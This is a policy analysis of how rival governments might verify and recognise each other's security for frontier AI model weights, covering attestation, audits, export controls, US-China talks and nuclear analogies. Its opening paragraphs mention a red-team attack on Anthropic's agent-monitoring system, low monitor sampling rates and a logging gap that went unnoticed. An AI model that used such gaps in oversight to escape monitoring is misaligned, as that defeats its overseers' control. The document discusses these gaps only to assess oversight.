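A penetration test produces stronger evidence because someone tries to break the defences. In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. By August, Anthropic had fixed some of them. It omitted descriptions of certain other weaknesses in the monitoring from its public report, partly to keep them out of future AI models' training data.

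Tests for the highest security levels still lack agreed methods. The experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked specifications for top-tier test attacks as the field's second most cost-effective project, and auditing protocols for AI companies as the seventh most important. These rankings deserve some caution because three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells both services, and its researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. The paper discloses this, and RAND gave the disclosure to the independent reviewers.

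Continuous monitoring gives the most current information, but only about the traffic it covers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitors read all of one category of internal AI traffic and 0.2% or less of some others. If ten requests are harmful and a monitor reads a random 0.2% of all requests, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.998^10, or about 2%. Logging can also fail unnoticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting that turned off Anthropic's biological-risk blocking filters for outside contractors also turned off the log of what those filters would have flagged. A foreign government that received a log with no flagged requests would need to know how much traffic the log covered and who could turn it off.

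### Hardware attestation step by step

With hardware attestation, the evidence comes from a chip instead of a person. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, explains that it lets a developer control when and where others can decrypt its weights. That would suit a developer that wanted to run a model in a foreign data centre. The procedure works as follows:

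1. The developer encrypts the weights and signs a list of conditions that the receiving machine must meet.
2. The software that will run the model starts in a protected part of that machine. It asks a key broker, the service that controls the decryption key, for a challenge that works only once.
3. The machine's processor, and the AI chip if the conditions demand it, produce signed evidence. This ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a temporary transport key. The measurement is a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
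4. The broker verifies the signatures and traces the certificates back to the chipmakers. It checks that nobody has revoked them and that the evidence is fresh, so an attacker cannot reuse an old answer.
5. If everything matches, the broker locks the decryption key so that only that launch of the software can open it. If anything does not match, the broker withholds the key.

The developer has to trust several parties' keys, most importantly the chipmakers' signing keys, because the broker accepts as genuine any chip whose certificate leads back to them. A government that could force a chipmaker to certify a fake chip could have the decryption key sent to a machine it fully controls. The developer also has to trust whoever runs the broker, and the host has to trust the software the developer chose.

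OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence, because it runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. A test suite of 91 checks confirms the logic works but skips the cryptographic verification of AI chips. Pogorelec also points out that a valid signature does not show whether the key is authorised or one that an attacker has extracted from the hardware. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and a host state would have the chips in its own building.

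Attestation still has an unusual advantage for rivals, because it reveals very little to the assessor about how a site defends itself. But the result is narrow, since a chip can show which software started but not whether that software has flaws or whether a guard took a bribe. The developer can refuse to issue further keys if conditions change, but cannot recall weights that someone has already copied in readable form.

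### Four ways to organise the checking

An institution must also be able to demand evidence and act on it. For the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for lessons in American rules for protecting dangerous sites and sensitive data. They refer to seven compliance regimes but list eight, which cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified work by contractors, other defence contracting, government cloud services, health records and payment cards. They also reviewed earlier studies and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

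Mitch and colleagues found that a regime needs leadership with enough authority and expertise, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and their security had more gaps. They also outlined four ways to govern the security of AI developers.

| Model | Who checks | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
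|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | A new institute in the Commerce Department, with inspections and government penetration tests | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | An outside assessor, before a government programme authorises the developer | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | An outside auditor, whose work a committee reviews | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
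| Self-regulation with government help | Mainly the company itself | Low | Low | Low |

The researchers graded by judgement rather than measurement, and they warn that some features of the older regimes reflect political bargains. The comparison still exposes a problem for mutual recognition. Government enforcement offers the best chance of defending weights against foreign states, because a government can compel access and test defences with its own attackers. But a rival would find the result hardest to trust, because the certifying government has the most influence over it. Private auditors might look more neutral, but they would probably apply weaker requirements, since developers could stay out of a voluntary scheme.

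### Grading the audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit of a company's safety and security deserves. The lowest level, AAL-1, covers audits of particular systems over a limited period. The highest, AAL-4, requires continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, and that could support an international agreement. They also want auditors to have deep and secure access to confidential information, and they examine alternatives to having the developer pay for audits.

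The European criteria of 1991 similarly separated what a product did from how thoroughly evaluators had checked it. A similar scheme for weights would have a security level for the defences and an assurance level for the evidence behind them. The December dispute was partly about the lack of an assurance level. Anthropic and its critics could have agreed that a review had placed the company near level 3 and still disagreed about how far to trust that review.

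However, an assurance level cannot make the auditor trustworthy. A rival government might accept that AAL-4 would detect deception by a company but doubt that it would detect deception by the company's own government, which could tamper with the auditors' equipment or order staff to take part. The highest level would also require the most access, so the most convincing audit would be the hardest for a rival to obtain.

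### Who could inspect under the law

The European Union has given a regulator more access to models than the United States has. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 92 lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model and lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including source code. These enforcement powers have applied since August 2026. Article 92 mentions no right to enter a data centre, so it is better suited to testing what a model can do than to checking who could steal it.

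In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and require developers to supply material on request, which could include the weights. Having the weights would give evaluators excellent access, but the department would have to protect its copy. A foreign government assessing the developer's security would therefore have to consider the department's as well.

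The companies support some public role. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers and model hosts to secure the systems they control, and to support independent assessments. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) classes the unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. Reporting a theft is much less demanding than letting an inspector in, and it helps only if the company notices the theft.

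None of these arrangements gives a foreign government a right to inspect. The European regulator's access to an American model depends on the company wanting to sell in Europe, just as Britain's access to Huawei's source code depends on Huawei wanting to sell in Britain. The regulator's access might therefore not extend to a model that the developer kept for internal use.

### What METR saw and what the public saw

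METR's 2026 work at Anthropic is a good test of how far confidential access can persuade outsiders. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers, test results and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

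METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders could examine some of the reasoning. An analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, but including other developers' models reduced this to 1.4.

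According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company could redact anything that was not already public, and said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR also explained that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

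The agreement did let METR say whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether important findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had gone further in one respect for its *2025 pilot risk report* by showing METR all the redacted text and asking whether the redactions were appropriate. Terms like these help readers judge how much a verdict depends on hidden evidence, with little burden on the company.

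Such assessments work less well for readers who do not already trust the assessor. METR and Anthropic are both American, Anthropic had invited METR in, and nobody suspected the evaluators of planning to steal anything. Even so, Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence from the public because competitors might learn from it. A rival government that doubted METR would want its own expert to see that evidence, so Anthropic would have to reveal it to one of the parties it had most reason to keep out.

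## Proposals and talks on recognition between rival states, 2023 to 2026

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify the countries whose laws and regulators met them. Companies would still answer to their own governments. Because outsiders would examine the government that regulates a developer, this approach could keep a rival's experts out of the developer's data centre.

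### Certifying countries

Each country would license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. Trager and colleagues gave example thresholds of 10^24 computing operations for a model and 1,000 chips for a data centre. Licence conditions would include weight protection. Regulators would require measures against unauthorised copying, companies would have to show that their systems were secure, and data centres would need strong defences against attackers. The IAIO would check whether a country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. Its certificate would cover the whole country, so a foreign government could not learn from it which attackers a particular site could withstand.

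To enforce the certificate, participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries. They could also make these bans a condition of certification. Governments often avoid punishing a violator because each hopes that others will do it. Because the ban would already be in national law, a government would have to use up some of its political support to stop enforcing it.

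The proposal borrows from three existing bodies.

| Body | What it assesses | Consequence of a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How well a state oversees its airlines and airports | Other states can ban its airlines |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Whether a state follows shipping standards | Foreign ports can delay, detain or turn away its ships |
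| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Whether a state has laws against money laundering and makes them work | FATF puts the state on a "grey" or "black" list |

Aviation is good evidence that rivals can recognise each other's certificates. China's civil aviation law accepts foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. The US aviation regulator also judges other countries' oversight against ICAO standards. But governments don't gain when a foreign airliner crashes, whereas they might gain from a rival's poorly protected weights. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the interests of the powerful states diverge more in AI than in aviation. Aviation authorities can also stop flights quickly when they have doubts, but no similar step would recover stolen weights. The United Kingdom, for example, stopped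 flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015 after an airliner leaving the Egyptian resort crashed.

The proposal would appeal to rivals mainly because each country's regulator would inspect its own developers. Trager and colleagues worry that states would use an international inspectorate to learn each other's technical secrets. Even writing the standards could reveal some. To set a sensible computing threshold, for example, the IAIO might need to know how efficient the best training methods had become. A state could recommend a threshold without explaining it, but its rival would have little reason to agree.

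Jurisdictional certification requires outsiders to trust the regulator instead of the data centre. They could read the law and count inspections and penalties, but could not easily tell whether a regulator that was strict with criminals would also stop its country's intelligence service from copying foreign weights.

National rules also differ too much for a simple comparison. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all twenty addressed the same subjects in similar terms but differed in nearly everything else. Seventeen defined the models their rules covered, but only the European Union and South Korea used a numerical threshold for a property of the model. The IAIO would therefore have to judge the rules' results, as FATF does, which leaves more room for dispute than checking their text.

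### Chips as an incentive

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, ties the incentive more closely to chips. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation. Exporters would have considerable leverage because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield suggests that national rules could eventually require RAND's security levels, and that companies might need help from their intelligence agencies to reach SL4 or SL5. Such help would be sensible for a country's own models, but a foreign developer would hesitate to store its weights in a building those agencies had helped secure.

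Access to chips is a weaker incentive for China than for most countries. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, and Trager and colleagues expect that China would need certification to receive them but could still be refused. The incentive would also weaken as Huawei's processors improved.

### Who would write the standard

Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the regime and let others join. The choice of founders matters. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that could write safety standards with help from AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models. The first is the original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly rich allies of the United States. The second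 is either that group plus China, or the United States and China alone. The third is the existing ISO/IEC committee on AI, which had 39 participating members in August 2024.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, with or without the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
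| ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

Responsiveness means how quickly a group could write and revise a standard. The like-minded group scores well because its members agree on more, but China might reject the result as illegitimate. A standard backed by both the United States and China would probably spread to other countries, although the two would negotiate it largely in private. The obstacles are American suspicion of China's conduct in international organisations and China's likely reluctance to join a forum full of American partners. The ISO/IEC committee has the broadest membership, but it typically revises standards every five years, which is far too slow for a tier that depends on attackers' tools.

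These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest how rivals might divide a tier scheme. They could start with what a company must do after a theft, which resembles an incident plan. Deciding how strong an attack a site must survive is more like setting a safety threshold, and the paper leaves thresholds to like-minded countries. China would then have to accept test levels it had not helped to set.

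### Why verifying an agreement requires secure weights

Two states that agreed to limit how they used AI would also need each other's model weights to be secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. If both promise to run a powerful model only with certain safeguards, inspectors can monitor its use at a data centre as long as the weights cannot leave. Once a copy has left, someone can run it elsewhere while the monitored site still looks normal. Each state therefore needs its own evidence that the other's weights have stayed in place.

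An ordinary security tier would not supply all of that evidence, because it describes how well a site resists theft, whereas Scher and Thiergart are concerned with governments that might secretly break an agreement. A site could earn SL5 by keeping out foreign spies and still let its own government take a copy.

Other checks need a secure place where sensitive material can be examined. An inspecting state could repeat part of a declared training run to confirm that the developer had described it honestly, but both sides would have to trust that the data centre used for this would not leak the developer's code or data. States testing a rival's model would also need to know that it is the same model the developer uses. Hardware attestation could help show this without revealing the weights, but current chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

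One of the more practical ideas is to limit how much data can flow between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still be used to answer questions in text, but could not efficiently join a large training run spread over many sites. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to the code. The draft SL5 standard uses a similar limit to slow the theft of weights, so one physical control could serve both purposes.

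But the two purposes may need different limits. At 100 megabits a second, copying a two-terabyte model takes about 44 hours. Ordinary training across sites involves repeatedly exchanging updates of roughly that size, so the delay would make it impractical. A thief has to send the file only once and might accept a two-day wait. A rival could therefore be satisfied that a site was not breaking a training agreement even though the site's weights were still easy to steal.

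Scher and Thiergart list protecting weights among the tasks to start early, and most of the verification methods they discuss need years of development. Physical inspections could often replace the missing technology, but the problem of access would return. Scher and Thiergart note that an agreement might be unnecessary if the United States kept its lead through strict chip controls and very strong weight security. Better protection can thus make a deal easier to verify while giving the leading state less reason to want one.

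### Security conditions in export controls

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required licences to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also set security standards for storing such weights abroad and treated 18 allies more favourably than other countries. Governments that aligned their export controls and technology security with American policy could receive larger chip allowances. This was the closest the United States came to rewarding a country for its security rules, but American officials would have judged whether those rules were good enough.

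The rule was never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. It objected to the burden on companies and the harm to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had put in a second tier. Grading rivals would probably cause more resentment than grading friendly countries did.

On 12 June 2026 the department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The department could use the same powers to demand a security certificate. But because it can already restrict a model on its own authority, it has little need to commit to accepting foreign certificates.

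### The US and China talks of 2026

The United States and China agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Officials discussed AI again in September alongside trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

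Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit, but it ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The next day both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what would happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

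According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described on 10 November what Washington expected from the dialogue: incident alerts, exchanges of good practice in testing advanced models before release, and keeping human judgement in command. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

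No good public evidence shows that protecting model weights has been on the agenda. Bessent did not include it among the subjects he named on 10 November, and a general commitment to safety does not imply it, since a government can want careful testing without wanting its rival's models to be harder to steal. But officials may have discussed it privately, and Wu describes China's statement on the September summit as one page with few details.

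Bessent wanted either side to be able to use the incident channel to report serious incidents involving its own models, which might include the theft of a dangerous model's weights. But reporting a theft would reveal to a rival that the company's defences had failed, so a government might prefer to wait until they were repaired.

### Reasons to recognise or refuse

Both governments have reason to keep powerful models away from criminals. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which its national cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, lists theft of a model's parameters among the risks of AI. This suggests that China sees such theft as a problem, but not that it would accept foreign auditors.

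The former US officials in Chow's report said that talks could give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. An inspection of Chinese data centres would reveal much more, and Beijing could refuse one for that reason. Washington also has reason to be cautious, because recognition that led to more exports of chips or models could help China get ahead in AI. *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest AI risk for the United States.

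Chinese commentary also shows why Beijing could find security conditions hard to accept. In September the news site Guancha (观察者网) accused Bessent of again hyping a "theory" that China steals AI (*美财长放话：这是反制中国的一种方式*, 2026). Guancha does not speak for the government, but Chinese officials might fear that accepting American conditions would look like admitting the charge. They would also want something in return. In November the two countries were still arguing over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026), and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American curbs on chips.

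Each government may also want to keep its own chance of stealing the other's weights, though neither is likely to admit it. SL3 should stop criminals and insiders, so a state could welcome it in its rival's data centres while expecting its own spies to get in anyway. SL4 and SL5 would obstruct those spies. Each state might therefore prefer SL5 for itself and SL3 for its rival, which would make SL3 the easiest level for them to agree on.

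A hypothetical example shows why agreement is harder at higher levels. Suppose an agreement would cut each state's chance of stealing the other's best model from 40% to 10%. The leading state would lose 100 units of value if its model were stolen and gain 60 by stealing its rival's. The agreement lowers its expected loss by 30 units (30% of 100) and its expected gain by 18 (30% of 60), so it benefits. If the trailing state would lose 60 from theft and gain 100 by stealing, its expected loss falls by only 18 while its expected gain falls by 30, so it refuses. The leader could also get its 30 units by improving its own security, and it would keep its chance to steal. It needs its rival's cooperation mainly when its weights are on the rival's soil or when it fears that a third party will steal the rival's model.

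### Developers who publish their weights

Security tiers cannot protect published weights, and DeepSeek and Alibaba often publish theirs. If Chinese developers published all their weights, recognition would mostly protect American companies' secrets, and China would have little to gain from it.

But even a developer that intends to publish its weights has reason to protect them until then. If it tests a finished model for three months, a thief who takes the weights on the first day gets them three months early, in a version that may lack the final safeguards. The tests might also persuade the developer not to publish, which would achieve little if the weights had already leaked. Testing before release, which Bessent put on the November agenda, is a safeguard only if the weights stay secure until the tests are over.

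Published models also need protection against tampering. An intruder who altered the weights before release could plant hidden behaviour in every downloaded copy. The developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the file so that users can detect later changes, but a fingerprint made after the tampering would match the altered file. RAND designed its levels to prevent theft, though controls on who can access the weights also make tampering harder.

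Publishing models could matter more under jurisdictional certification than under security tiers for individual sites. Trager and colleagues propose that company licences depend partly on following guidance about sharing models. A country that let developers publish models others considered too dangerous might not be certified, however well it guarded its data centres.

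## A tier scheme worked through and tested against the earlier disputes

Both rivals lose when a criminal gang steals a model, but each may hope that its own spies can steal the other's. A tier scheme could therefore require more trust at the lower tiers than at the upper ones. The scheme in the following table is hypothetical. No government has proposed it, and its test conditions and time limits are only illustrations. It uses RAND's classes of attacker, and the tiers have names instead of numbers because "level 3" already means different things on different scales.

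| Tier | Attacker resisted | Outcome tested | Evidence required | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | One skilled professional with $10,000 and several weeks (OC2) | Testers outside the site fail to reach a dummy weights file in two weeks | Audit and test by a laboratory in the certifying state | 12 months |
| Syndicate | Ten professionals with $1 million and several months, or an insider (OC3) | Outside testers, and others with a senior researcher's access, fail to remove the file in six weeks | The same, plus a measured limit on outbound data | 6 months |
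| State | 100 people with $10 million and a year (OC4) | Testers who already control one server in the secure area remove less than a tenth of the file in 60 days | The same, plus a separate audit and test by a second assessor | 6 months |
| Top | 1,000 people with up to $1 billion and several years (OC5) | None | A government declaration, notice of incidents and invited visits | Declaration renewed every year |

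The dummy file is as large as the real weights and sits behind the same controls, but stealing it harms nobody. Testers have less time than real attackers, so the site compensates by giving them its network plans and letting them use the best AI models that such attackers could obtain. A certificate covers every site that holds a copy of the weights.

At the state tier, a limit on outbound data would not be enough by itself. At one megabit a second, testers who used the whole connection could remove a tenth of a two-terabyte file in about 18.5 days, so the site would also have to notice them before then.

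### Who accepts what

Other states recognise opportunist and syndicate certificates in full, without repeating the assessment. This goes further than the CCRA, whose members promise full recognition for most products only at the lowest grades. The case for going further is that the certifying state usually wants to keep criminals away from its own models, so it has little reason to exaggerate how secure they are.

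That reason is weaker at the state tier, where a certificate could discourage a rival's spies whether or not it was deserved. A state certificate therefore needs a pass from a second assessor that both governments accept. Each government could list laboratories in third countries, and the other could strike out those it distrusted. If no laboratories remained, the governments would not recognise each other's certificates at this tier. The second assessor would keep its detailed findings at the site and tell the recognising state only the result, the date, the tests it ran and anything the host had refused to show it.

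Some events end a certificate early, including a theft, the arrival of much stronger hacking models and a flaw in a component the site relies on. Encryption is a recent example of a component at risk. On 2 December 2026 US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use, although *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) adds that adversaries are already collecting data to unlock later. A thief could do the same with encrypted weights. Each certificate should therefore list the encryption methods it depends on, and the site should report the loss of an encrypted copy as a theft.

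### How much confidence a pass gives

A second assessor costs money and exposes the site to more people, so it matters how much confidence its result adds. Suppose 1,000 sites apply for the state tier and 700 meet its requirements. Far fewer such sites exist, but the round number makes the arithmetic easier.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 sites meet the tier. A strict laboratory passes 95% of the sites that meet it and 20% of those that don't, so it issues 665 correct passes and 60 wrong ones. The chance that a site with a pass meets the tier is 665 ÷ 725, or about 92%. A lenient laboratory also passes 95% of the sites that meet the tier, but it passes 60% of those that don't. It issues 665 correct passes and 180 wrong ones, and the chance falls to 665 ÷ 845, or about 79%.

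Now suppose that each site needs a pass from both laboratories and that their errors are independent, meaning that one laboratory's mistake about a site makes the other's no more likely. A good site passes both with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. A bad site passes both with probability 0.20 × 0.60, or 12%. About 632 good sites and 36 bad ones pass, so about 95% of the sites that pass are good.

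| Who must pass the site | Good sites passed | Bad sites passed | Chance that a pass is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict laboratory | 665 | 60 | 92% |
| Lenient laboratory | 665 | 180 | 79% |
| Both, with independent errors | 632 | 36 | 95% |
| Both, when the lenient one passes every site the strict one passes | 665 | 60 | 92% |
| Both, when the host misleads the strict one into the lenient one's results | 665 | 180 | 79% |

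The requirement for two passes also has a cost. The number of good sites that fail rises from 35 to about 68.

Shared methods can stop the two laboratories' errors from being independent. If both learned from the same manual and use the same list of attacks, they will tend to miss the same weakness, as evaluators of Infineon's chips did for years. In the extreme case in the fourth row, the lenient laboratory contributes nothing. Pressure from the host government can be worse, because it affects what both laboratories see. Officials could warn the site's guards of the test dates, add staff for the week or leave a poorly protected copy of the weights off the list of sites. The strict laboratory might then pass the same 180 bad sites as the lenient one. A second assessor therefore needs to use its own methods and choose its own dates.

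The recognising state would also not know the error rates. It could estimate them by asking each laboratory to examine replica networks with planted weaknesses, but a reliable estimate would take many trials. If a laboratory wrongly passed four out of 20 replicas (20%), its true error rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%.

The share of applicants that deserve the tier has an even larger effect. The general formula is

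confidence = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of applicants that meet the tier, s is the share of good sites that pass, and f is the share of bad sites that pass. If only 30% of applicants met the tier, a pass from the strict laboratory would be right 67% of the time, and passes from both would be right 76% of the time. If only 5% did, the figures would be 20% and 28%. Very few sites could withstand the most capable states, so even a good laboratory would issue mostly wrong certificates at the top tier. This is one reason to have no certificates there.

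### Nuclear security as a model for the top tier

Governments already protect nuclear material under common rules without certifying each other's sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) guidance, INFCIRC/225, sorts material into categories by type and quantity and recommends stronger protection for the more dangerous ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) gives the thresholds for Category I, the most dangerous, as 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium or uranium-233, or 5 kg of unirradiated uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%.

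Rivals helped to establish these rules. In January 1978 the United States, the Soviet Union and 13 other governments sent the IAEA common guidelines for nuclear exports, including criteria for levels of physical protection. Under a later version circulated by the IAEA, the supplier and the recipient agree on the level of protection, and the recipient's government provides it. US export regulations require recipient countries to provide protection at least comparable to that set out in INFCIRC/225, according to FindLaw. More recently, China, Russia and the United States each judged the amended treaty on protecting nuclear material adequate, in statements collected by Hiroshima for Peace.

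The governments agree much less on who may check a site's security. Each state assesses its own threats and decides which attackers its sites must withstand. It normally keeps the details secret, because they draw on intelligence and would help an attacker. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that none of the 27 US nuclear cooperation agreements gave American officials a specific right to verify the protection of material they had supplied. The officials could visit only with the partner's permission.

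The IAEA also sends advisory missions to countries that ask for them. Five to nine experts normally spend two weeks comparing a country's practices with international guidance (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews*, 2016). The mission guidelines say that it is not an inspection or an audit. The host country controls the report and decides whether to release any of it. The Netherlands, Hungary and Canada have published findings about their national rules, but the usual press release contains no findings.

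Rivals have accepted these terms. In 2017 an expert from Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, led the first such mission to China, which reviewed security at the Fangjiashan nuclear power plant (IAEA, 2017). The IAEA has also completed a mission to the United States (IAEA, 2024). More than 60 countries had hosted missions by May 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025). The Chinese case is good evidence that a state will show a rival's expert how it guards a sensitive site if it can choose the site and keep the findings. It is weaker evidence about a state's most secret sites, since Fangjiashan is a civilian power station.

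Visits can also correct false confidence. American teams made 55 visits to foreign sites from 1994 to 2010 and found that the sites met IAEA guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21. The results of the other seven are unknown. Nearly all of these partner countries had promised adequate protection, so the United States would have been wrong fairly often if it had relied on declarations alone. GAO also describes a country that improved its site's security after a visit. Access was patchy, however, and in 2015 GAO identified 11 key sites, holding more than 3,500 kg of American highly enriched uranium, that US agencies had not visited in over 20 years.

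Invitations can stop when relations worsen. According to the Belfer Center, Russia and the United States had cooperated for two decades to keep bomb material from terrorists. Arms Control Today (2015) reports that Russian officials ended American access to the facilities of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, in December 2014. Both countries still had reason to fear nuclear terrorism.

States have been more consistent about reporting incidents. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 4,626 reports to an IAEA database from 1993 to 2025, of which 730 concerned thefts or attempted thefts. Most of the thefts happened during authorised transport, a pattern that a single country might not have noticed. A similar database for model weights might show that thieves favour transfers between data centres. It would probably miss the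 worst cases, which governments might not detect or admit.

The top tier would borrow these arrangements. Governments would agree on categories of model and on guidance for protecting each one. Each government would declare every year that its sites followed the guidance, but would keep its assessment of likely attackers secret. It would report thefts through an agreed channel and occasionally invite foreign experts to a site of its choice. Rivals would get a common vocabulary, some contact between their experts and an early warning if dangerous weights reached a third party, but no proof that any site could keep out a rival's intelligence service.

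The comparison with nuclear material fails in several ways. An owner can discover that plutonium has been stolen by weighing what remains, but stealing weights leaves the original file intact. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that copying the file is trivial for someone with unthrottled access. The United States can demand the return of some nuclear exports if the recipient tests a bomb. It has never used that right, and an equivalent right over weights would be almost useless.

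Nuclear categories also rest on physical quantities that both sides can measure, while a model's danger depends on what it can do, which is harder to agree on and can change after further training. Probably the most important difference is that the likely thief of top-tier weights is the rival government itself. Nuclear security is mainly about terrorists and other non-state thieves, whom rival governments have a common interest in stopping.

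### Five tests

*A demand for source code.* A government might refuse to recognise a certificate until it has read the source code of the software that guards the weights. China's rules for security products led to a similar dispute. At the lower tiers, a reasonable answer is that the certificate depends on whether testers could steal the file. At the state tier, the second assessor could read the code on the developer's premises and check that the site was running the same version. The developer would have to reveal its access controls but not its training methods. This compromise works if the government wants assurance, but not if it wants its own copy of the code or if the assessor's home country could force the assessor to hand over what it learned. At the top tier, the host could decline, and the rival would have little to rely on.

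*An ownership ban on laboratories.* A rule like the American ban on radio-testing laboratories with prohibited owners would do the most damage at the lower tiers, where recognition depends on a laboratory in the certifying state. If the United States applied such a rule, it could reject many Chinese certificates for the opportunist and syndicate tiers without disputing any test result. The scheme could require a third-country laboratory at these tiers too, but recognition would then be slower and more expensive. The state tier would be less affected. If the second assessor were the strict laboratory in the example, the United States could ignore the Chinese laboratory's result and its confidence would fall only from 95% to 92%. A ban that also covered assessors with offices in China might leave no laboratory that both governments accepted.

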